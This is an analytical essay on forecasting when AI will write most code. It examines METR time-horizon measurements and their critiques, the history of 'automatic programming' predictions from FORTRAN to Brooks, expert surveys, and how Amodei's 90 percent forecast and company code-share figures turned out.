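The table shows how little we can infer about 99 percent reliability from a 50 percent horizon, and the 16-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

Even the 80 percent figures are less solid than they look. METR describes the 80 percent horizon as "kind of an afterthought", and it isn't a separate measurement, because METR's curve has only two parameters. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that if an agent gets better at tasks so long that it succeeds only a fifth of the time, the fitted curve flattens and the 80 percent horizon can fall.

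METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50 and 80 percent trends have been very similar. If so, agents that succeed at a task half the time should eventually become reliable at it. With a constant failure rate and a 3.6-month doubling time, going from 50 to 80 percent on 27-hour tasks would take about six months, and going from 50 to 99 percent would take 22 months. Using GPT-5's slope instead of a constant failure rate, going from 50 to 99 percent would take 29 months.

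### From hours to percentages

To convert a time horizon into a percentage of tasks covered, a forecaster needs to know how many tasks there are of each length. No good data on this exist, so suppose for illustration that half of engineers' tasks take one hour, 30 percent take eight hours and 20 percent take 80 hours.

Under the constant-failure model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes 97 percent of the one-hour tasks, 81 percent of the eight-hour tasks and 13 percent of the 80-hour tasks. Overall, it completes 76 percent of the tasks, but these account for only 24 percent of the total hours of work, because the 80-hour tasks contain 85 percent of those hours.

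Covering 95 percent of the tasks would require a horizon of about 240 hours, and covering 99 percent would require about 1,300. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will reach those levels around the end of October 2027 and in July 2028. If the tasks are weighted by hours, the same targets require horizons of about 930 and 4,700 hours, which agents would reach in June 2028 and February 2029 at the same rate.

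These dates look precise, but they depend heavily on the invented mix. The next table counts each task equally and changes only the mix.

| Mix of tasks | Coverage with a 27-hour horizon | Date of 95 percent | Date of 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent take 1 hour, 30 percent take 8, 20 percent take 80 | 76 percent | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| The same, but the longest tasks take 400 hours | 73 percent | June 2028 | March 2029 |
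| 60 percent take 1 hour, 35 percent take 8, 5 percent take 80 | 88 percent | May 2027 | February 2028 |

The first two mixes would be hard to tell apart today, because their coverage differs by only three points. Yet lengthening the longest tasks from two weeks to ten delays the 95 percent date by more than seven months. Current agents fail at nearly all of the longest tasks in both mixes, so their results give little information about how much harder the remaining work is.

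Other assumptions matter about as much. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, success on the original mix reaches 95 percent in February 2028 and 99 percent in January 2029. With a constant failure rate but a seven-month doubling time, the dates become September 2028 and February 2030.

Changing one assumption at a time gives 95 percent dates between May 2027 and September 2028, a range of 16 months. On a fast exponential trend, even large disagreements about the work change the date fairly little, which could encourage someone who defends percentage forecasts. But all these calculations assume that the measured horizons are right and that agents do as well on engineers' tasks as on METR's tasks of the same length.

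### Doubts about the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the times METR assigns to its tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurement from people for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks more often lack usable measurements because paying several people to spend days on the same task is expensive.

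Some of the estimates are clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* discusses a task its author wrote in an easy and a hard version for HCAST, one of the collections METR uses. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, and tried several other changes:

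- In every variation, the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent.
- Adding the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that defeated most people can look shorter than it was.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

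The doubling time is more robust than the levels because if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. At the current pace, an error in the level by a factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast date by only a little over four months.

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. Recent horizons would then be too low, and the doubling time would be even shorter than it appears. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this possible bias without more data from METR.

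Statistical choices have also affected time-horizon estimates. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake. Correcting it had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models. The results had become more sensitive to such choices as the best models approached the limit of the task suite.

### Is each doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, published a more basic critique in October. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and the curve predicted held-out results better. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that longer tasks in that range are barely harder for AI.

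Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. More generally, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. Even perfectly exponential growth in horizons doesn't show that AI gets better by the same amount every few months.

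This is a bigger problem for interpreting past progress than for extrapolating from today. The best models now have time horizons far beyond 30 minutes, and above 30 minutes Nguyen and Fithian find a relationship close to METR's straight line. But their data stop well short of work-year tasks, and the relationship could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, at those longer lengths.

*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from the method. METR assumes a logistic curve and mostly adds models that it expects to set a record, and AI companies are trying to improve on just this kind of task. If so, solving one more long task would be enough to keep a new model on trend. Nguyen and Fithian's account answers part of this, though the concern about companies training for these tasks is harder to dismiss. METR doesn't use release dates when it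 estimates horizons, so the formula doesn't force them to grow exponentially over time, and the two statisticians don't dispute that they have.

### Neat tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are unusually tidy, and they don't depend on earlier conversations or knowledge of a particular codebase. METR acknowledges this, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

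Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use the chart, which many post as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading, but it defends the trend by pointing to other domains, where it found similar exponential growth at different absolute levels. The critic replied in Transformer that those benchmarks aren't independent evidence. Many of them also rely on unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long humans take to do them, and AI companies train hard for all of them.

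Both could be right, since a trend can be real on tidy tasks and still be a poor guide to untidy ones. The best way to find out is to measure horizons on real work. Naam estimates that by September the best 80 percent horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates give a similar number. The October rates were 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50 percent at a task length of about 2.2 hours and 80 percent at about 16 minutes.

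At 50 percent reliability, though, METR's horizon of 27 hours is only about 12 times as long as OpenAI's 2.2. The gap is much larger at 80 percent because success at OpenAI depends only weakly on task length. Many failures there probably have other causes, such as a vague request or a missing permission. If a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, no agent could have an 80 percent horizon on them, however capable. Naam's ratio of 133 therefore probably overstates how far behind the agents are. A factor of 12 is still large, equivalent to about 13 months of progress at the current pace.

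### Software that an agent can check for itself

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that agents do far better than METR's figures suggest on some real software tasks, those that need few new ideas and have results that are easy and inexpensive to verify. Greenblatt estimated that by 1 March 2026, public models had a 50 percent horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if they could spend about as much as a person would cost. That is around 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, and Greenblatt thought a factor of more than 100 was plausible. The earlier expectation had been a factor of about four.

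An agent can start such a project by writing a large set of tests. It then changes the code, runs the tests, fixes whatever fails and repeats this until the budget runs out. It can make many bad decisions and still succeed, because most of them show up as failed tests and few ruin the project. Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate doesn't hold in this case. An agent that catches and fixes nearly all its mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the one before.

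Easy checking also helps AI companies train their models, but Greenblatt thinks this matters less than whether the agent can check its own work as it goes. Agents do much worse on tasks that only the company can check, almost as badly as on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On one project, their program roughly matched a large commercial one in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents and sometimes had to tell them to keep going. On an AI research task where progress depended on finding good ideas, the agents made between a few days and a little over a week of progress.

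The result comes from a handful of projects that Greenblatt doesn't name, and the months of work are one person's estimate. But it is consistent with the C compiler and the other well-specified programs that agents have written. Greenblatt also expected that even at the end of 2026, the 90 percent reliability horizon on these tasks would be closer to hours or days than months.

Greenblatt also estimated that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. The gap appears larger in OpenAI's October figures. It may have widened since the spring, as Naam argues, or the two estimates may cover different kinds of work.

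The same generation of models can have a horizon of a few hours on the work that researchers delegate, about a day on METR's tasks, and months on a program with a good set of tests. A forecast of "a one-month horizon" needs to specify the kind of task, just as a forecast of "95 percent" does.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, faced this problem when it used METR's data to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a steady 3.6-month doubling time, that change alone brings the predicted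 date forward by almost six months.

By August the group was less sure that any time horizon was a suitable target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, although METR's trials show that this speedup is hard to measure.

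## How did earlier predictions of automatic programming turn out?

People have predicted since the 1950s that computers would soon program themselves. Many gave no date, and the dated predictions were mostly wrong. Several forecasters correctly predicted which work would disappear but said little about what programmers would do afterward.

### FORTRAN and the end of coding

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote instructions in a form close to the machine's numeric codes. IBM started the FORTRAN project to let them write formulas in something like ordinary algebra, which a compiler would translate. In its preliminary report, IBM (1954) predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

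The report supported this with a breakdown of costs. Of every dollar spent on solving a problem by computer, less than 25 cents went to analysis and programming and more than 25 cents to the staff who did the coding and debugging. Computer time cost about 25 cents for debugging and another 25 for the final run. IBM therefore expected that removing coding and debugging would cut the cost by more than half. It also estimated that they took more than three quarters of the elapsed time, which implies that problems would take less than a quarter as long without them. Amdahl's law, published 13 years later, uses the same reasoning.

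IBM listed "coding" separately from "programming". Programming meant working out the procedure, and coding meant turning it into machine instructions. *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques*, a set of MIT notes from summer 1954, divides the preparation of a program into eight steps, of which coding is the third. The notes describe coding, typing and debugging as essentially routine, so a computer might in principle do them.

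By that definition, the prediction about coding came true. According to BCS, John Backus's team at IBM built the first FORTRAN compiler between 1954 and 1957, and programmers who used it no longer had to write most machine instructions by hand. They still had to debug, because people also make mistakes in formulas. The Microsoft developers in the survey described earlier still spent 9 percent of their week debugging, nearly as much as they spent coding. IBM soon made a more modest claim, promising in its *Fortran Programmers Primer* relief from a considerable amount of "clerical" work.

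### Simon's deadlines

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made much broader predictions, with deadlines. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes a 1960 essay in which Simon expected machines to be capable of every human function in organizations in "much less than twenty-five years", or well before 1985. Simon also thought it would be surprising if computers didn't match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, as Gorelik (2026) recounts in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*.

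All three deadlines passed decades before anything like this happened. Simon's best-known prediction about programmers had no deadline. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, the AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes Simon's view that the occupation was far more likely to "become extinct" than all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. The occupation was growing very fast at the time. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* reports that the United States had no computer programmers in 1945 and at least 100,000 by 1967, when industry observers thought it needed 50,000 more immediately.

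Simon reasoned about jobs more carefully than his deadlines suggest. In the 1960 essay, he pointed out that a machine's ability to do a job doesn't determine whether anyone will use it for that. If computers are a thousand times faster than people at bookkeeping but only a hundred times faster at taking dictation, companies will use them mainly for bookkeeping, and the share of stenographers on the staff may even rise. Amodei draws the same distinction between capability and use today. So Simon could have been right about what machines would be able to do by 1985 without most people losing their jobs.

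### Applications without programmers

By the early 1980s, software companies were selling "fourth-generation languages", in which a user describes the desired result, such as a sales report by region, and the system works out the steps. The consultant James Martin became their best-known advocate with *Application development without programmers* (Martin, 1982). Willison (2025) quotes the book's preface, where Martin argues that computers had become cheaper than people. Martin thought the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most future computers would have to work at least partly without programmers.

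Martin set no date for this, but it has happened. Billions of people own computers and have never hired a programmer. However, his prediction was about the number of programmers per computer, and readers of the book's title could easily take it as a prediction about the profession. If the number of programmers triples while the number of computers grows a hundredfold, the number of programmers per computer falls by 97 percent.

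The tools replaced some programming. Gorelik credits the fourth-generation wave with spreadsheets, report builders and SQL, a language for querying databases. D. Richard Hipp, the creator of the database SQLite, recalls in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that companies once paid COBOL programmers to write the code for such queries. SQL let people specify what they wanted in a few lines. Hipp says the programmers stayed and their job changed a little.

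Other claims from the period were bolder. In 1981 a small British company released The Last One, a program that generated BASIC code from the user's menu choices. The name meant that this was supposed to be the last program a human would need to write. A magazine-style review, *The Last One*, claimed that it produced bug-free code within minutes, but the reviewer still expected programmers to keep their jobs and enjoy them more. In New Zealand, a 1983 newspaper article, *Want to be a programmer?*, reported that 38 programming aids were available to "help get rid of programmers". It also reported that the number of people working in computer operating had tripled since 1971.

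Japan's government funded the most expensive attempt, the Fifth Generation project. It began in 1982 with a ten-year plan and, by Gorelik's figures, a budget of about ¥57 billion, or $320 million. It aimed to build machines that reasoned in formal logic and communicated in something close to ordinary language, so that people could state a problem instead of programming a solution. The project produced specialized hardware, but ordinary computers from companies such as Sun and Intel overtook it before the decade ended. Language models came close to the project's 1992 goal roughly 30 years late, and they did it by learning from huge amounts of text instead of using hand-written logic.

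Gorelik cites American employment figures showing that in 2000 there were about 700,000 "computer programmers", who mostly write code to someone else's design, and about as many "software developers", who also work out what to build. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. The occupation closest to pure coding shrank by 39 percent, while the two together grew by about half. Some of that shift may only be a change of job title. It's also unclear how much of the growth came from better tools, since computers became far cheaper and more common over the same years.

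### Why the goal kept moving

Programmers who wrote FORTRAN formulas in 1960 would have said that the compiler did the coding, but later programmers used "coding" to mean writing the formulas.

The meaning of "automatic programming" shifted in the same way. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas called the term "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". His oldest example was a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, who used it for an assembler. Programmers had been punching holes in paper tape to represent each instruction. With Gorn's system they could write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the holes. Later researchers used the term for FORTRAN, and then for whatever compilers couldn't yet do. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an undated project description from the research institute SRI, notes that assemblers and compilers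 had already taken over some of the programmer's tasks, and says it seemed inevitable that computers would take over the design of algorithms too.

*A Global View of Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1973) defined the field as using a computer to help carry out a task that a user specifies. Balzer found that this definition covered every existing compiler, debugging tool and text editor, so a forecast that used it would already have been met when it was made.

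A percentage forecast has the same weakness if it doesn't define "coding". By the 1954 definition, compilers have written nearly all code for decades. If engineers come to call writing instructions for agents "coding", people may still do most of the coding even after agents write every line of Python.

Gorelik concludes from this history that each wave of tools automated a chore and left people with the real job of deciding what a program should do. That fits every tool up to about 2020, but the history is weaker evidence about language models, which don't share a limitation of the earlier tools. Parnas observed that when a specification describes an algorithm, writing it is already programming, and that when it doesn't, the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient". A coding agent can choose a reasonable algorithm by itself from a plain description of what users want. Parnas was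 right that automatic programming wouldn't rescue the missile-defence software under discussion in 1985, but his general remark no longer describes the best tools.

### Rich and Waters on the myths

Charles Rich and Richard Waters spent years at MIT building the Programmer's Apprentice, a system meant to assist programmers rather than replace them. Their review of the field, *Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1988), criticizes what they call the "cocktail party" version of the idea. In that version, a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief request, and a system with no expertise outside programming turns it into an efficient program, in any field and without human help.

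Rich and Waters developed the critique further in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992). Their first objection was that a short request for an accounting system makes sense only to someone who knows accounting. A system that takes short requests on every subject therefore has to be an expert in every subject, and they saw no hint that AI was close to having such broad expertise. Developers had to compromise by building for programmers instead of ordinary users, restricting the system to a narrow field, or settling for an assistant.

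Their second objection is that nobody can write a complete set of requirements. In their example of a cash machine, it's easy to say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount. But a complete description would also have to cover the layout of every screen, protection against fraud by the bank's own staff, and the right response to every possible error in the machine, the network and the central computer. Human programmers get by without a complete description because they make a good-faith effort to fill the gaps. People also change their minds once they see a first version, so they and the programmer have to keep talking.

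Rich and Waters also rejected the idea that programming would end. They expected users who got their own tools to become programmers themselves, as spreadsheet users already had. Complicated spreadsheets are about as hard to maintain as programs. They also expected companies to use any gain in productivity to attempt "enormous" applications instead of "merely huge" ones.

Language models have largely removed the first obstacle. They know a good deal about accounting and most other fields, and they understand ordinary English, which Rich and Waters considered far beyond the AI of 1992. The second obstacle has lasted longer. In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that its simulated colleagues held. The programmer Jason Gorman, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that knowing exactly what to ask for was the hard part with punched cards and still is with language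 models. But human engineers also struggle with incomplete requirements, so an AI might still handle them equally well.

*Automated Software Engineering*, an Aalto University course page, still teaches the 1988 list and concludes that full automation remains a myth. Part of its evidence is out of date, since it says the best language models can solve "some" GitHub issues.

### Brooks's nine tenths

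Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the most precise of these arguments in the 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties of deciding exactly what the program should do and designing parts that fit together come from the problem itself. The accidental ones come from the tools, such as having to express the design in an awkward language or wait hours for a test run. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

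The argument for this uses the same formula as Amdahl's law. If accidental work is a share *a* of all effort, a tool that removes all of it makes the work 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, which reaches 10 only if *a* is at least nine tenths. Brooks thought that high-level languages and other past advances had already brought the share well below that. In a 1995 follow-up, he estimated it at half or less, in which case even a perfect tool could at most double productivity. The same formula applies to IBM's figures from 1954. If coding and debugging took three quarters of the elapsed time, removing them completely would have given a fourfold gain.

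By most accounts, the ten-year forecast proved correct. Programmers got better languages, cheaper computers and the web, but no single tool multiplied their output by ten.

The formula still holds for language models, but *a* should stand for something different. Brooks assumed that tools would help mainly with accidental work and that people would do the essential part. Today's agents also propose designs, choose data structures and ask users what they meant. Suppose accidental work is half the total and an AI does all of it. If the AI also does four fifths of the essential half, people are left with a tenth of the original work, and output can rise tenfold if checking takes no time. So whether AI turns out to be Brooks's silver bullet depends mostly on how much of the essential work it can do, and the amount of code it writes is a poor measure of that.

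Some essential decisions may also stay with people even if AI could make them well. An agent can suggest a refund policy for an online shop, but the owner may still want to choose it. How much of engineers' time such decisions take would have to be measured. Brooks's estimate that essential work as a whole takes half their time was a guess based on experience.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

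In a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. One task was to write concise, efficient, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The system would get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists.

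The table compares this forecast with three others from the same survey. The middle column gives the year by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of success.

| Task | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, though not at the tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
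| Write a readable quicksort in Python | 2024 | Language models could do it by about 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT could do it by about 2023 |

The quicksort date refers to OpenAI's original Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, not today's agent of the same name. It could write a quicksort from a one-line description. A strict grader might object that the survey allowed only a specification and examples, and that the model had seen many quicksorts in public code. The researchers in 2016 may well have pictured a system that would work out the method itself. But the question didn't exclude remembered solutions, and even a grader who waited for the more capable models of 2023 would still have to count the milestone as reached early.

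These forecasts were much easier to grade than Simon's prediction about "any work that a man can do," which has no obvious test. Anyone can give a model the quicksort task and check the result. The survey also counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to, which avoided most of the confusion between capability and use.

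Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and, with 2,778 researchers, in 2023. Between those two surveys, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for the other 11, with an average shift of only about one year. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved far more, from about 2060 in the 2016 and 2022 surveys to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT.

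The 2023 survey also added harder programming tasks. Researchers gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same chance that it could download and fine-tune a language model without help. Current agents can very probably do both, at least in simple cases, which would make these forecasts too cautious as well. But agents may not do such work dependably. In the Stripe tests described earlier, only 29.4 percent of their attempts to connect software to a payment system passed every check.

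The surveys also show that a question's wording can strongly affect the answer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be much later than the first. The researchers gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

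## What happened to the predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code?

Dario Amodei made his 90 percent forecast on 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (official transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

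The window for the first forecast was 10 June to 10 September 2025. The second was only that something may happen, so no outcome by March 2026 could have proved it wrong. Neither forecast specifies a company, a country or a way of counting.

Amodei also said programmers would still have to settle the overall design, make the new code work with code other people had written, and use common sense to judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as those tasks remained. He expected AI to eventually take over "all those little islands" too, but gave no date.

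Amodei predicted that AI would write nearly all of the world's code, or at least Anthropic's, within about half a year. That was bold even for Anthropic's code alone. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025.

### About half of merged code in October 2025

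In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". He complained that people thought the prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. The next month he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first answer.

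Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research graded the forecast that October, using these statements and private conversations, some of them with Anthropic employees. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines across Anthropic and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90 percent than 50 if it included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run only once. But Greenblatt thought most people would take the forecast to mean merged code, and so judged that it had failed. It looked likely to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, which was 9 to 15 months after it was made instead of 3 to 6.

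This one miss is fairly weak evidence of how good a forecaster Amodei is. Greenblatt took "three to six months" to mean a best guess of about four and a half months, with roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six and therefore a 35 percent chance of being late. One forecaster gains a bit on another by giving twice as much probability to what happened. Greenblatt, who had expected the forecast to fail, guessed that the gain over Amodei was a little over one bit. Someone who had put the chance of a miss at 80 percent would have gained 1.2 bits, and someone certain of a miss would have gained only 1.5.

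Greenblatt was more bothered that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted the miss, since Amodei has an incentive to make his predictions look right and AI progress look fast. Greenblatt's 50 percent figure is itself an estimate based on what people said, and Anthropic hadn't published data that could confirm it.

### Was the forecast right by early 2026?

A more favorable view is that Amodei was right about the direction and only a few months off. In January 2026 Boris Cherny said AI was writing close to 100 percent of Anthropic's code, and in February Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. Amodei also told Patel that AI in general had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, and a delay of several months is small by that standard.

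Some support comes from outside the AI companies. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison, an independent developer, discusses a company policy that forbids anyone to type code, an idea that had seemed crazy to him six months earlier. By April 2026, "probably 95%" of the code he produced was code he hadn't typed himself. But he is an early and expert user of these tools, so he probably isn't typical.

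Anthropic's own measurement was lower than the 90 percent or more that its leaders had stated. As of May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged, which does not clearly reach 90 percent. According to a footnote, the leaders' figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines merged to production.

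The footnote also gives two reasons to think the 80 percent is too low. Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and ordinary software, not people, generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Suppose Claude is credited with 80 of every 100 lines and ordinary software generated 10 of the other 20. Excluding those 10 raises Claude's share to 80 out of 90, or 89 percent.

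Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the other 20 percent would still be 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have typed more code by hand after handing most of it to Claude, so a good part of that 20 percent was probably not typed by them.

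The forecast probably came true at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, a few months after Amodei's deadline and within the range Greenblatt expected.

### Figures from other companies

Amodei's prediction was about "the code" in general, though, and Anthropic writes very little of it. Google employs many more programmers. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the company's figures as 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in its latest announcement, from April 2026. Human developers review the code afterward. Snap, which makes Snapchat, reported at least 65 percent in the same month.

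In 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share of code written by AI at up to 30 percent. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI generates fantastic Python code* calls this number "fuzzy at best", partly because "AI-generated" can include autocomplete. If a developer types the first half of a line and accepts a suggestion for the second half, a company could credit the AI with half a line, a whole line or nothing.

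Surveys rely on developers' own estimates. A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, put AI's share of code at 47 percent. OpenAI's September report on its research gives no code share. OpenAI says there that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell coding tools or the models behind them, and these companies benefit when AI's share looks high. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them because most of the code is private.

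Some companies have also made the share of code written with AI a target. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta expected 65 percent of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75 percent of their committed code in the first half of 2026. An engineer with such a target has a reason to ask an agent for a one-word change, even when typing it themselves would be quicker.

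### An independent estimate

The best-known independent estimate, from *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), is based on public code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a given Python function, a self-contained block of code. Their human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. To create matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description.

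Daniotti and colleagues used a classifier to score how likely each of 31 million functions from GitHub was to be AI-written. When the classifier compares a random AI-written function with a random human-written one, it gives the AI-written one the higher score about 96 percent of the time. They estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1 percent of new or substantially changed Python functions by American contributors. The estimates were 24.3 percent for Germany, 21.6 percent for India and 11.7 percent for China, though many Chinese programmers use a different site, Gitee. In the United States, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for an estimated 41 percent of their code, and the most experienced users for 28 percent.

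The team's institute, the Complexity Science Hub, gives 29 percent for the version published in *Science* in 2026. Its summary says AI "currently" writes this share, but the data end in 2024, according to another of its pages, *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*. The gap between the 29 percent and Google's 75 percent therefore mostly reflects the different dates of the two figures.

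The estimate for the end of 2024 is close to Google's 25 percent but far above Anthropic's figure. It seems unlikely that Claude wrote only a few percent of the code at Anthropic, its developer, while AI wrote 30 percent of ordinary American open-source Python. One likely explanation is that Anthropic's staff were copying code from a chatbot into their editors, as the company says people did at the time, and that its attribution system missed the copied lines. The classifier could also label too many functions as AI-written, because its AI examples came straight from a model, while real developers edit what they paste.

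| Date | Source of the figure | AI's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | 25 percent | New code at the company |
| December 2024 | Daniotti and colleagues | 29 to 30 percent | Python functions by US contributors to public projects on GitHub |
| 2025 | Microsoft | Up to 30 percent | Company code, perhaps including autocomplete |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50 percent | New code at the company |
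| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50 percent | Merged lines at Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Cherny, at Anthropic | Nearly 100 percent | Code at the company, by his own account |
| April 2026 | Google | 75 percent | New code at the company |
| April 2026 | Snap | At least 65 percent | New code at the company |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80 percent | Lines merged to production |
| 2026 | JetBrains | 47 percent | Code, according to a survey |

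None of these covers all the world's code. Some broader evidence comes from two figures that Anthropic cites to show the strain on GitHub. The site recorded about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025, or 19 million a week, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week. If people still make 19 million a week themselves, most of the other 93 percent presumably come from agents. This is weak evidence about the share of code that AI writes, because a commit can contain one line or a thousand, and agents may commit more often than people do.

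A survey figure of 47 percent could be accurate even if AI now writes more than 90 percent of all new code. Suppose nine developers each produce 100 lines a day, 40 of them written by AI, while the tenth runs a group of agents that produce 9,000 lines. The average developer's AI share is 46 percent, but AI wrote 9,360 of the 9,900 lines, or 95 percent. Amodei's words, "90 percent of the code", fit the share of total lines better, but readers probably imagined a typical programmer.

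### Kevin Scott's 95 percent

Three weeks after Amodei's interview, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, made the best-known forecast that uses 95 percent. In the 20VC podcast episode *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World* (2025), released on 31 March 2025, Scott said he expected AI to generate 95 percent of code within five years, or by the end of March 2030.

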